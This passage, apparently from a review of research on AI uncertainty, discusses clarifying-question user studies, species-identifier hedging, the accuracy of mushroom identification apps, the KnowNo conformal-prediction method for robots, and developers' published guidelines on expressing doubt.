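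Comparing answers also doesn't reveal a mistake that every model makes. If all three called the planimeter a pantograph, the tool would list the name under "agreements", and one participant said she felt "pretty secure" about what appeared there. A description of the parts would be more useful than another model's answer. A blind user holding the instrument could check the description by feeling the two hinged arms and the small wheel, but couldn't confirm the name by touch. Another participant made a similar point about a medicine bottle that one model called square and another round, since he could have checked its shape by touch.

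### After the model asks a question

In the learning experiments described earlier, a question counted as helpful if the answer improved the model's next reply. Asking a question may also change how carefully the user reads that reply. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people and a text-only assistant that asked clarifying questions about preferences rather than unfamiliar objects.

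Each participant worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half the participants first answered two questions from the assistant, and the rest got a recommendation immediately. In two of the three decisions, the recommendation broke a stated requirement. For example, if a user needed a lock installed within a week and said they preferred to install it themselves, the assistant would recommend a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive.

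| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Average time evaluating it | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The questions made people more likely to accept both correct and faulty recommendations, but hardly changed how well they told the two apart. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty recommendations was 22 points without questions and 24 points with them. Whether asking helps users therefore depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If accepting a faulty recommendation does four times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the figures in the table imply that asking is better only when fewer than about 22% of recommendations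 are faulty. This calculation leaves out the benefit of a recommendation that suits the user better.

Among the people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation when the fault was in a part they had been asked about, and 43% did when it was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a topic feels settled once the assistant has asked about it and followed the answer. The replies also matched people's stated preferences more closely in those parts, which could also explain the difference, and the experiment couldn't separate the two explanations.

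Something similar could happen after a model asks the user for an explanation. Suppose the user says that the instrument is a polar planimeter, and the model then gives wrong instructions for using it. The correct name in the reply shows that the model used the explanation, so the user may check the instructions less carefully. No experiment described here tested this.

The recorded times don't include answering the questions, so the study doesn't show whether asking saves time overall. Participants didn't find the questions much effort (2.8 out of 7), but they answered only six in a session that typically lasted 17 minutes, and they were paid to be there. A laboratory study of this length can measure how people treat the next reply, but not how they feel after fifty questions in a month, which would decide whether a user of Mouchon's system kept explaining things to it or turned it off.

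The gap in evidence is even larger for refusals. None of the experiments in this section included a condition in which the system declined to answer, so they give no direct evidence on whether people respond to a refusal by searching elsewhere, rephrasing the question or switching to a model that will guess.

### Species identifiers and poisonous mushrooms

iNaturalist, a website and app for recording wild plants, animals and fungi, has put a broader-category hedge in front of the public. Its image classifier scores the species it has learned. If the likely ones share a genus or a family, the app can display a message that it is "pretty sure" of that group, with a list of possible species underneath. If no group scores highly enough, the message is that the app isn't confident enough to make a recommendation, but the list of suggestions still appears. Other users can then confirm or correct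 the name.

The classifier learns only species with enough photographs, so it cannot name a rare one. The broader group it suggests can still be right, as it often was in Deng and colleagues' test on unfamiliar categories. The list of species is less safe, because a hurried user can choose the first name and ignore the more cautious message above it.

That choice can have serious consequences when the object is a mushroom. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (Hodgson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2023) tested three apps on 78 specimens from Australia. The last column covers the death cap, which causes many of the world's fatal mushroom poisonings.

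| App | All specimens identified | Poisonous specimens identified | Death caps identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

No app was close to reliable enough for someone deciding what to eat. If eating a poisonous mushroom is a thousand times as bad as a correct identification is good, Chow's rule requires a probability above 0.999 before the app names an edible species. But the percentages don't separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. Calling a death cap an edible species could kill someone, whereas calling it "a mushroom in the genus *Amanita*" fails to identify the species but would give a careful forager reason to leave it alone.

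Researchers can calculate rates from a test like this because they know how many photographs they submitted. A news story or hospital case report about someone who ate a poisonous mushroom after an app misidentified it establishes that the harm can happen and may show how, for instance that the person saw no warning. It can't show how often, since nobody counts the people who used the same app and came to no harm, or who distrusted its answer and threw the mushroom away.

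### Robots that ask for help

A robot that guesses wrongly may damage something before anyone can correct it. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) describe KnowNo, which they designed to make a robot ask a person for help when its instructions leave more than one reasonable action. In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter.

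KnowNo uses a method called conformal prediction to set its cut-off:

1. A language model writes several possible actions as multiple-choice options and gives each one a probability.
2. The developers collect practice scenarios in which they know the right option. For each, they record 1 minus the probability of that option, so a high number means that the model gave the right action little weight.
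3. They sort these numbers and choose the cut-off according to the success rate they want. With 99 scenarios and a target of 85%, they take the 85th smallest.
4. In use, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 minus the cut-off. If one option is left, it acts. Otherwise, it asks.

Suppose the 85th smallest number is 0.70, so the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. If the plastic bowl has 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.41, the robot keeps both and asks which one the person means. If the plastic bowl has 0.80, the robot picks it up.

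The remaining options will include the right action in at least 85% of cases on average, provided that new scenarios resemble the practice ones. KnowNo's cut-off therefore has a known relation to success, unlike Mouchon's fixed cut-offs. A target above 85% would lower the cut-off for keeping an option, so the robot would ask more often. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

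The guarantee would not cover an instrument unlike anything in the practice scenarios. A robot calibrated on kitchen objects might give "pick up the pantograph" a probability of 0.90 while looking at a planimeter, and it would act without asking. The calculation also assumes that the person answers correctly.

How often a robot has to ask depends on who is talking to it. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tests whether robots decline questions about their surroundings that they can't answer. In one example, an elderly person asks about an air conditioner on the wall in two ways, and only one wording allows a direct answer. In the paper's user study, people with less formal education tended to ask more ambiguous questions. A robot that asks or declines whenever the wording is unclear would therefore interrupt some groups of users more than others, and an average help rate would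 not show the difference.

### Developers' behaviour guidelines

Developers have published rules on when their models should express doubt or ask questions. These include the OpenAI Model Spec, described in the first section, and the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge where it matters, to avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has, and to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

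Both documents describe what the model should express, which is easier to specify than how users will interpret it. "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and "I'm pretty sure it's" both express doubt, but in the text experiment above, reliance on them differed by 48 percentage points. The guidelines don't specify which phrase matches which probability, so developers have to find out themselves.

In the Model Spec's example of a blurred pill bottle, the model should ask for the medication's name. A sighted user can read the name off the bottle, but a blind user may have sent the photograph because they couldn't, and would do better with advice on how to turn the bottle for another picture.
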